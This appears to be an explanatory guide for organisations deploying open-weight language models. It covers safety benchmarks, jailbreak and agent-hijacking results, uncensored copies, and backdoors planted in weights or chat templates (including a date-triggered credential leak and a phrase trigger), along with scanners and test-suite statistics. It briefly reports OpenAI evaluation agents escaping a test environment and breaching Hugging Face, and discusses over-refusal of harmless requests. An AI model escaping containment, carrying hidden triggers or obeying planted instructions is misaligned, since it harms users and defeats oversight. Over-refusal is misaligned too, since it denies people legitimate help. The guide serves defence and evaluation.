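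DeepSeek checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels against human judgements and found that they agreed more than 95% of the time. An error of a few percentage points would hardly affect the drop from 85.9% to 4.3%, but it could change the order of DeepSeek's ranking of models. In that ranking, the rate of unsafe answers to direct questions was 8.5% for R1 with the system, 9.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

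The HarmBench result needs more caution. DeepSeek found that R1 did poorly on questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", and HarmBench counts compliance as unsafe. Printing a song may infringe copyright, but that is a different kind of failure from explaining how to hurt someone. Without knowing how many failures were of this kind, the score of 35.0 is weak evidence of how often R1 would help with something dangerous. The in-house test is better evidence because its unsafe rate was high under all four headings.

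Comparisons with rival models are also uneven because DeepSeek tested some of them through hosted services that have their own filters. In its benchmark tests, it counted a block by these filters as a safe response. DeepSeek suspects that strict filtering is why o1 rejected half of the direct questions. It is fairer to compare hosted rivals with R1 plus its safety system, and other downloadable weights with R1 alone.

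R1 did unusually badly compared with other downloadable weights. DeepSeek attributes the weakness of open models under jailbreaks to the lack of a risk control system in local copies. But jailbreaks produced unsafe answers from Qwen2.5, another open model, only 29.7% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o's 30.4%. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model as R1, gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time without the risk control system. The missing filters explain why nothing caught R1's unsafe answers, but V3 also lacked them, so R1 probably produced more unsafe answers because of something in its own training. A recipient therefore cannot apply R1's 85.9% to open-weight models in general, especially since R1 is nearly two years old.

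### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Outside testers have more recently checked Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US centre CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as a recipient would. It left the model's trained refusals intact and added no filters. It tested American models with the filters that the public gets, so it compared a set of weights with complete services.

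CAISI sent GLM-5.2 requests for help with 30 cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test is far narrower than DeepSeek's, but it suggests that refusals trained into open weights can resist familiar jailbreaks much better than R1's did.

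The refusals disappeared when the request was not openly malicious. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, each requiring a working attack on a vulnerable version of the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Each task could run to 300 messages, and GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work unless the request is overtly malicious. The weights alone therefore do little to stop someone who can describe an attack as routine engineering.

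SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found the same lack of resistance. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology (biology useful for both legitimate research and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2 did refuse requests in CAISI's first test, but CAISI had written those 30 requests to sound malicious. A recipient who tries only openly criminal requests could easily overestimate the model's safety.

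CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result suggests that the model's refusals are weak, but does not show that its answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

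GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping an AI agent will follow them instead of its user's. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. If a recipient wants an assistant to read pupils' or customers' documents, the weights therefore give its users some protection.

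When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. All these tests used weights with their refusals still in place, so CAISI treats its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse that model.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a newer source of comparisons, a safety index, at the start of December. The company runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and tests proprietary models through their developers' services. It gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. The index deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.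 A recipient can use it to choose between models, but the homework company would need other evidence of how a model treats a pupil's personal information.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The harshest assessment of GLM-5.3 comes from Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors.

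Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a free alternative is unsafe. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym test) but well behind at turning them into working attacks. Z.ai therefore offers for download a model close to the one Anthropic restricts. A finding that GLM-5.3 lacks meaningful safeguards helps Anthropic sell its products and supports its policy of limited access.

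The finding is still plausible. CAISI and SaferAI do not sell models, and both had already found weak resistance to cyber tasks in the previous version, though CAISI is a US government body assessing a Chinese company. The comparison with Claude is harder to interpret because Anthropic tested Claude with its safeguards on. The filters around the model may account for much of the difference, so the result doesn't show how Claude's weights would behave alone. The 64% to 100% figures also don't show whether GLM-5.3 is more or less resistant than R1, because DeepSeek used different attacks on a much wider range of subjects.

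AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. This should concern even recipients with no interest in cybersecurity, because product builders often rely on written instructions to limit a model to its intended tasks.

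According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said at launch that GLM-5.3 had multiple layers of protection, though only the refusal training comes with the weights. Axios reports that the company also argues that open models can act as an "open shield" for defenders.

There is a good case for defensive use. Axios also reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models declined to help. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reports using GLM-5.3 to find flaws, including some in operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. Fixing those would protect people who never use the model. Baptista and Chen note that turning a flaw into a working attack is a standard part of defensive research, so GLM-5.2's compliance on all ten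 of CAISI's exploit tasks could be what a security team wants. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

Defenders can also use closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use a gap like this to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. But as Hugging Face's experience shows, a stronger model is of little use to defenders if it refuses the work.

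It is less clear how much harm has followed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI is a competitor of Z.ai, and its own evaluation agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face weeks earlier. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Interconnects knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. This is only weak evidence against the more alarming predictions, because investigators may take months to understand an attack, and a copy running on an attacker's own machine leaves no logs with Z.ai.

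A recipient can decide what to do about GLM-5.3's weak refusals without settling that dispute. A security firm may want the model to develop exploits, and would focus on limiting who can use it and which systems it can reach. The homework company can block requests for working exploits and lose very little, because its pupils don't need them.

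## Checking the origin and integrity of the files

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's results for R1 apply to the weights that each model's developer published. Someone who downloads a copy from another account may get a different model under a similar name, or a file that installs malware when it loads. Recipients should check the files, starting with their source, before they first run the model.

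### Tracing a copy to the original release

In May 2026, a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. The account that posted it, Open-OSS, had copied the original model card almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that a script in the repository fetched and ran software that steals information from Windows computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the repository showed more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though someone had almost certainly inflated the figure. Popularity and a convincing model card therefore don't prove where a model came from. It is safer to start at the developer's own website, follow its link to the repository and check the account name letter by letter.

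Many recipients will want a derivative model, which is a modified copy of the released weights. Developers typically publish weights at full numerical precision, and volunteers make the compressed files that people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, across about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification and redistribution make it easier for one party to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is accountable.

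A recipient can trace a model back to its developer by finding the parent model named in the model card or the repository's metadata, opening the parent's page, and repeating these steps until it reaches the developer. It should note who made each change and what they changed. If a model in this chain is missing, the recipient doesn't know all the changes made to its copy.

### Copies with the refusals removed

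10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced the spread of models deliberately altered to remove their refusals. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 12,360 related repositories on Hugging Face: 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges with other models and 178 datasets. After a new tool automated the removal of refusals in late 2025, the number of new original altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

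These counts are approximate. 10a Labs had a language model sort the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. Its total is nearly twice the 6,500 models that Stokel-Walker counted in July, probably because Stokel-Walker relied on tags while 10a Labs also searched names and known accounts. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from a larger pool of 17,104 search results, some of which came up only because they shared a name with a mainstream model.

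A product builder can easily pick up one of these copies by mistake. One student developer's account held 364 compressed copies of altered models among more than 26,000 conversions, most of them ordinary. An altered model can also come with an application. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to one. Nearly a third used the Dolphin family, mainly because Ollama, a program for running models locally, can install it with a single command. The application's developer usually chose the altered model on purpose, but a company that later builds on the application may not notice it.

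Labels help, but some models lack them. Of the original altered models, 21% had no metadata showing how they were altered. 10a Labs could not identify the base model for 6.3% of the Hugging Face entries, mostly repackaged copies with custom names. Records can also disappear. After the study, an account that had published 936 compressed copies was no longer on Hugging Face, though further copies remained elsewhere.

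Removing a model's refusals can also change its answers to harmless questions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared two official models with altered versions from a single uploader, using identical prompts and software. The altered Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the official one, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The altered versions also used fewer words expressing doubt when criticising their own answers, although the study was not designed to test this. A homework helper built on such a copy might sound too confident even if pupils only asked it harmless questions.

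### Comparing hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The recipient computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the one the developer published. A mismatch may mean that the download was incomplete, that the developer has issued a new version, or that someone has tampered with the file.

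*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a match is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected hash. A malicious uploader can publish the correct hash of a malicious file. An honest platform could have the same problem if an intruder gained control of it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models to 9–13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder took credentials and moved through several internal clusters, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. An intruder who could alter a public model might also be able to alter the hash displayed beside it. Recipients should therefore get the expected hash through another channel, such as the developer's own website.

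A digital signature also shows who vouched for the files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common standard for signing models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the first step, writing a manifest that lists every file and its hash. The publisher signs the manifest, and the recipient checks the signature against the publisher's claimed identity, using a tool such as the one in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle platform has also adopted the standard.

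Compressed copies are harder to verify. Fogel and colleagues note that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or records of how the files were made. Compression also changes the hash, so a recipient cannot check a stranger's compressed file against the hash of the developer's original. The homework company could avoid this by downloading the official weights, verifying them and compressing them itself.

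### Files that can run code

Some model files can run a program on the recipient's computer as soon as they are loaded. These files usually use pickle, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources, because they can run any code their maker chose.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular, recently created repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle-based model files in 9.3% of them. Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 of these files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A recipient would get an ambiguous label for about a third of the scanned files. Choosing a format such as safetensors is simpler, because it stores the weights as plain numbers and cannot run code.

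A download can contain harmful code even if its weights are in a safe format. The fake Privacy Filter did its damage through a script separate from the weights. GGUF files contain a small template program, and Fogel and colleagues describe a 2024 flaw in one popular package that let a malicious template take over the computer. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but only users who update get the fix. The Hugging Face intruder got in similarly, using a dataset that made the company's servers run code while processing it. A recipient should read any script before running it, and load the model for the first time on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

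### The chat template, tokenizer and default settings

A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. The sequence doesn't show who is speaking unless markers are added, and a small program called the chat template adds them. For example, if the homework company's system prompt limits the helper to schoolwork and a pupil asks about volcanoes, the template puts the company's instructions between markers that open and close the system message. It marks the start and end of the pupil's question too, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The tokenizer converts all this into numbers, and the model continues from there.

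Each family of models has its own markers, which its developer uses in refusal training. Using the wrong markers can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, according to *ChatBug*, an earlier study cited by Fogel and colleagues. The weights are intact in such a case, so their hashes still match.

Someone can also alter a template on purpose. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models. The new lines inserted hidden instructions ahead of the operator's system prompt, but only when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. The models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. The researchers measured no loss of quality without it, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the change. In one set of tests on AI agents, the altered template made gpt-oss-20b carry out the attacker's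 task 69% of the time when the phrase appeared. No model in that set did so more than 0.8% of the time without the phrase.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded and later removed. The scanners check for malware and unsafe code, but these templates contained ordinary text and simple conditions. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

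The recipient can extract the template from its download and compare it line by line with the developer's official one. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical for a whole platform, because many organisations have good reasons to customise their templates, but a recipient checking a single model has only a few differences to read. The clearest warning sign is an unexplained condition that checks for particular words in the user's message.

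A recipient can also use the template as a safeguard. In a small test with one model per family, Fogel and colleagues combined a safety-oriented template with a safety-oriented system prompt and raised refusals of malicious requests by 12.5% on average. No model refused any of the harmless requests, but these came from a reading-comprehension test and were unlikely to trigger refusals.

The tokenizer must match the template. If it doesn't recognise a marker, it may break the marker into ordinary pieces of text, which can cause garbled output, answers that never end, or a model that starts writing the user's next message. A download's default settings may also control how random the output is, how long an answer can be and whether the model reasons before replying. The developer's published safety scores were measured under particular settings, so the recipient should compare its own settings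 with those. Some programs for running models use their own template formats, so it is worth inspecting the final text that reaches the model.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called a trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small model answered questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but it agreed with the user's mistake when the question began with "Quartz ledger:". The trigger can also be something ordinary, such as the date. The agent in *SilentCall* (2026) made an extra tool call that sent out credentials only when the system date was in 2026, so a recipient who tested it under an earlier date would have seen nothing wrong.

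Planting a backdoor may take little time and few changes to a model. Tanveer made Microsoft's Phi-2 produce a fixed word in response to a trigger by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters, which took less than six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for traces of such tampering. Models with backdoors tend to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts these fragments and tries parts of them as triggers. It then checks whether the model concentrates on the suspected trigger while largely ignoring the rest of the prompt, and whether the model's answers become unusually predictable. An approximate trigger often works too, which makes the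 search easier.

The table gives the main results for this scanner and two newer ones. Microsoft's figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover only backdoors that produce a fixed response.

| Scanner | Models with backdoors | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Detected 36 of 41 | Flagged 0 of 13 |
| Khilar, November 2026 | Recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | Flagged 0 of 6 in a separate test |
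| Tanveer, November 2026 | Classed 4 of 5 as backdoored and 1 as suspicious | Classed 17 of 17 as suspicious |

Microsoft's result is the most useful to a recipient, because the scanner needs no clean copy for comparison and handled models of up to 14 billion parameters. But it was tested on only 13 clean models, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in five. Khilar's method reads the weights without running the model, which is safer, but it requires the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions. Its main results come from models with well under a billion parameters. Tanveer's scanner cannot clear a model for use, since it marked every clean model as suspicious.

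The scanners may also do worse against other kinds of backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found that their own backdoored model showed only weak signs of the memorised data that Microsoft's scanner relies on. Their alternative trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour well above chance for several kinds of backdoor. But the researchers had put a few related prompts in the test set, and a recipient who doesn't know what to look for might not have any.

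Attackers can also adapt. Khilar trained eight models to keep their backdoors while avoiding the pattern the method looks for. The method failed on all eight, and the backdoors still worked every time. Some harmful training leaves no trigger to find. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for triggers cannot detect a model trained to write insecure code in general. Khilar also cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

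*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings of a multi-year US intelligence research programme. Weight analysis became much less effective on large models, while searching for triggers worked better but took far more computing power. Even a trigger that works may not be evidence of sabotage, because models sometimes learn similar weaknesses by accident. The programme found no way to remove a backdoor with certainty.

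A scan that recovers a working trigger is therefore a good reason to discard a copy and return to the original release. A clean result is weak evidence of safety, particularly for a large model from an unknown uploader. The homework company would reduce its risk more by using the developer's own files than by scanning a copy, because fewer people could have planted a backdoor in them. If it gives the helper tools, it should also inspect the tool calls, as *SilentCall* recommends.

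### A record of what arrived

A page of notes on which files and version the company downloaded, and from whom, can save a lot of work later. If a developer announces a fault in one version of its weights, the company can see at once whether it has that version. The company also keeps a record of the source if the uploader's account disappears.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Source | Account, repository, exact version and download date, with a saved copy of the model card |
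| Lineage | The original release and every later change, who made each one, and any gaps |
| Integrity | The hash of each file, where the expected hash came from, and who signed the files, if anyone |
| Code | File formats, and any scripts that came with the weights |
| Input and settings | The template, tokenizer and default settings, with every difference from the developer's |
| Scans | The tool, its version, the date and the result, including inconclusive results |

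The company should add a new entry whenever anyone fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the weights, because the old hashes and scan results will no longer apply.

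## Testing the model and the finished system

The homework company can check the files to confirm which model it has, but this won't show how the model will behave with pupils. The developer measured its published scores with other prompts and settings, and usually on the model alone. The company can get its own evidence by writing one suite of tests and running it on the model as received, after each change, and on the assembled system with its system prompt, filters and tools.

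Testing the untouched model gives a baseline for checking whether harmful answers become more common after the company fine-tunes or compresses the weights. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, warns that a new instruction in the system prompt can fix one kind of failure and cause another, and recommends rerunning the full test suite after such edits.

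Testing the assembled system comes closest to what a pupil will see. AI Verify Foundation (2025), which ran a testing pilot with IMDA, argues that testing has to shift its focus from the model to the whole application, because an application works in a particular context and has more parts that can go wrong. The company should still keep the model-only results, since a filter can hide the fact that a model has become less safe. If a filter catches nine in ten harmful answers and fine-tuning triples their number, the increase that reaches pupils may be too small to notice until one of them finds a phrasing that the filter misses. IMDA suggests testing each component alone and also switching components off one at a time to see how much the system depends on each.

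### From a list of users to a suite of tests

The company starts with a written list of who will use the helper, what they will use it for, and which outcomes the company cannot accept. Its users might be pupils aged 11 to 16 who want explanations, practice questions and comments on essays. Unacceptable outcomes might include encouraging self-harm, producing sexual content, helping a pupil hurt someone, and revealing another pupil's work. The list should also name subjects the helper must be able to discuss, such as genocide in history and reproduction in biology.

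IMDA treats a risk as more severe when it affects minors or involves a crisis such as suicide, and as more likely when users can type anything or someone has fine-tuned the model. A homework helper can easily have all of these features, so it needs more testing than a tool that summarises invoices for accountants.

| Part of the suite | Example for the homework helper | What counts as a failure |
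|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | A pupil asks how to injure a classmate | Usable help |
| Jailbreaks | The same request inside a role-play | Usable help |
| Harmless look-alikes | A question about gas attacks in the First World War | A refusal or a block |
| Vulnerable users | A pupil mentions self-harm while asking about an essay | Encouragement, or no mention of where to get help |
| Languages | The same messages in every language the pupils use | A clearly worse result than in English |
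| Long conversations | A pupil approaches a forbidden subject over 20 messages | A harmful answer at any point |
| Tool use | An uploaded worksheet contains hidden instructions | The helper follows them |

The harmless look-alikes measure over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a harmless request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) contrast "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" They found that stock refusal phrases in safety training encourage a model to rely on superficial cues, such as a risky-sounding word. Each harmful prompt in the suite should have a harmless partner with similar wording, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

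*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two ways of making a model safer that had similar results on harmful requests. Of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, the original model refused 53%, one of the safer models refused 66%, and the other refused 99%. Testing on harmful requests alone would not have shown that the last model had become nearly useless on sensitive subjects.

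Native speakers should write or check the prompts in each language, since a translated English prompt may miss how local pupils insult or threaten each other. IMDA organised a red-teaming exercise in which experts from nine Asian countries, working in their own languages, probed AI systems for weaknesses. They found that cultural stereotypes were not uncommon even in everyday use. DeepSeek reported uneven scores for R1 across 50 languages, which is another reason not to test only in English.

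Testing how a system responds to vulnerable users requires people who know what a good answer looks like. A teacher responsible for child protection could write the expected response to a message about self-harm, which is harder to define than a refusal. Most benchmarks send a single message, so testing long conversations also requires people, or an attacking model that revises its message after each reply.

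### Public benchmarks and their flaws

Public benchmarks save work and let the company compare its results with other people's, but they are less good at representing its pupils. The table lists some that cover parts of the suite.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Answers to 400 harmful requests in seven categories | A quarter of the requests concern copyright, where grades are least stable |
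| JailbreakBench | Harmful behaviour and resistance to jailbreaks | Counts only specific harmful details, so milder harm can pass |
| StrongREJECT | Whether answers to forbidden requests are specific and convincing | An answer can be upsetting without being useful to a criminal |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Answers to questions that usage policies forbid | Saturated with its original grader, which marks 97% of answers unsafe |
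| OR-Bench-Hard-1K | Refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic | Its prompts are ones that models often refuse, so it overstates everyday over-refusal |
| AILuminate | Socially harmful or illegal content | IMDA recommends it for Western contexts only |
| BIPIA | Whether a system obeys instructions planted in outside text | Its attacks are generic |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Safety of AI agents in 2,000 test cases | A low score may come from clumsy tool use as well as unsafe choices |

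A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the models that people want to compare. One category can become saturated before the rest. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports tests of six models in which none of HarmBench's 25 harassment requests produced an answer that the grader rated harmful. Those requests would hardly help the homework company judge which model handles bullying better. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, so the company should keep some of its own prompts private.

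CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp, shows how public and private tests can work together. According to IMDA, the testing company Advai began with 300 samples from PINT, a prompt-injection benchmark, and 100 prompts from BIPIA to get a quick first view. Advai then wrote 386 prompts of its own, using tricks such as doctored content and wording typical of scams, and found these essential for uncovering weaknesses particular to CheckMate.

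Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from AI Verify Foundation, are free programs that can run such tests and log the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, partly for organisations that deploy models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, gives more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That document deals mainly with capability and doesn't cover refusal tests or red teaming. IMDA's guide is more useful for those.

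### How many prompts are enough

If the company sends the helper 300 different messages about self-harm and finds no bad answers, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 good answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of prompts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. That bound is about 6% for 50 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size will expose common failures but cannot rule out rare ones.

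IMDA's guide underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect very rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 as the number needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, but at that rate 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing even one failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

Small failure rates also add up once people use the helper. A class of 30 pupils could make 100 jailbreak attempts in a lunch break. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

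These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If the company writes 30 messages and rewords each one slightly in ten ways, it has 300 prompts but perhaps little more information than from the original 30. In the worst case, where all ten versions of a message always get the same result, the upper bound after a run with no failures is nearly 10%, not 1%. Sending one prompt ten times has the same problem. A long conversation counts as one test, however many messages it contains.

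Comparing two versions takes more prompts than many people expect. Say the model as received fails on 2% of prompts and the company wants to know whether fine-tuning has raised this to 5%. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.02 and 0.05, the formula gives about 585, and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so the company should plan for roughly 590 prompts per version. With only 100 it would usually miss the change. It can often manage with fewer than 590 by running the same prompts on both versions and looking at those where the result differs.

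A benchmark score measures the model's performance on that benchmark's questions, but the company wants to know how the model will do on questions pupils have not asked yet. CAISI tested a statistical method for estimating this broader accuracy, using 22 models and three benchmarks. The method also estimates each question's difficulty, which could help the company find prompts that every version passes and replace them with harder ones.

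### Grading by another model

Few companies can pay people to read thousands of answers after every change. Most will use a judge, a language model that reads each answer and labels it safe or unsafe according to written instructions. Keyword scoring, a cheaper method, searches for phrases such as "I can't help", but a model can use that phrase and then help anyway. Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

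Judges make mistakes that an overall agreement rate can hide. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers and found that they agreed 90.8% of the time. The judge missed three of the 186 answers that people labeled unsafe, but it flagged 43 of the 314 they labeled safe.

Those errors would matter more for a safer model. If only 10 of 1,000 answers were unsafe and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, it would flag about 145 answers, of which roughly 135 would be harmless. The company would measure a failure rate of about 14.5% when the true rate was 1%. Because this judge rarely misses an unsafe answer, it is still useful for deciding which answers people should read.

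The company can check its judge by taking random samples of the answers the judge passed and the answers it flagged, then having two people label them without seeing the verdicts. The flagged sample shows how many flags are false alarms. The passed sample shows how much harm the judge misses. If people find nothing harmful in 300 passed answers, at most about 1% of all passed answers are likely to be harmful. The company should do this separately for each language and type of harm, because a judge that detects threats in English may miss them in Somali. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge, the judge's instructions or the model under test.

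Jailbreaks make grading harder because they can produce garbled or half-compliant answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four widely used judges against human labels on answers from four open-weight models, most of them under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This result can't be read as an error rate for all answers, because the study included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easiest to grade. Still, a flagged answer to a jailbreak is weak evidence until a person has read it.

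The judges' errors changed which attacks looked dangerous. In one comparison, a method that tries many variations of a request and keeps the most harmful-looking answer had the highest attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully). After the researchers corrected for false alarms, it had the lowest. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

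### How much the grading changes the score

The same judge can give very different results when its instructions are reworded. Zhang wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and had one judge apply each set to the same answers. The share of answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 7.9% to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM-5, but varied by only about two percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

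Most of this instability came from copyright requests. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points on them, but by only 4.3 on chemical and biological requests and 3.5 on cybercrime. The company can get a steadier HarmBench score by reporting copyright separately. The study shows that wording affects the verdicts, but it can't show which wording is right because Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human labels.

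*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a broader test of five benchmarks, all with harm categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. The test separated each benchmark's prompts from its scoring method, then graded 13 open models' answers to every set of prompts with every scoring method. For the same answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the share graded unsafe was 97% with that benchmark's own method, 45% with StrongREJECT's, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's.

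Much of this gap comes from different definitions of harm. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful details. For eight of the 13 models in the study, changing the scoring method altered the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive.

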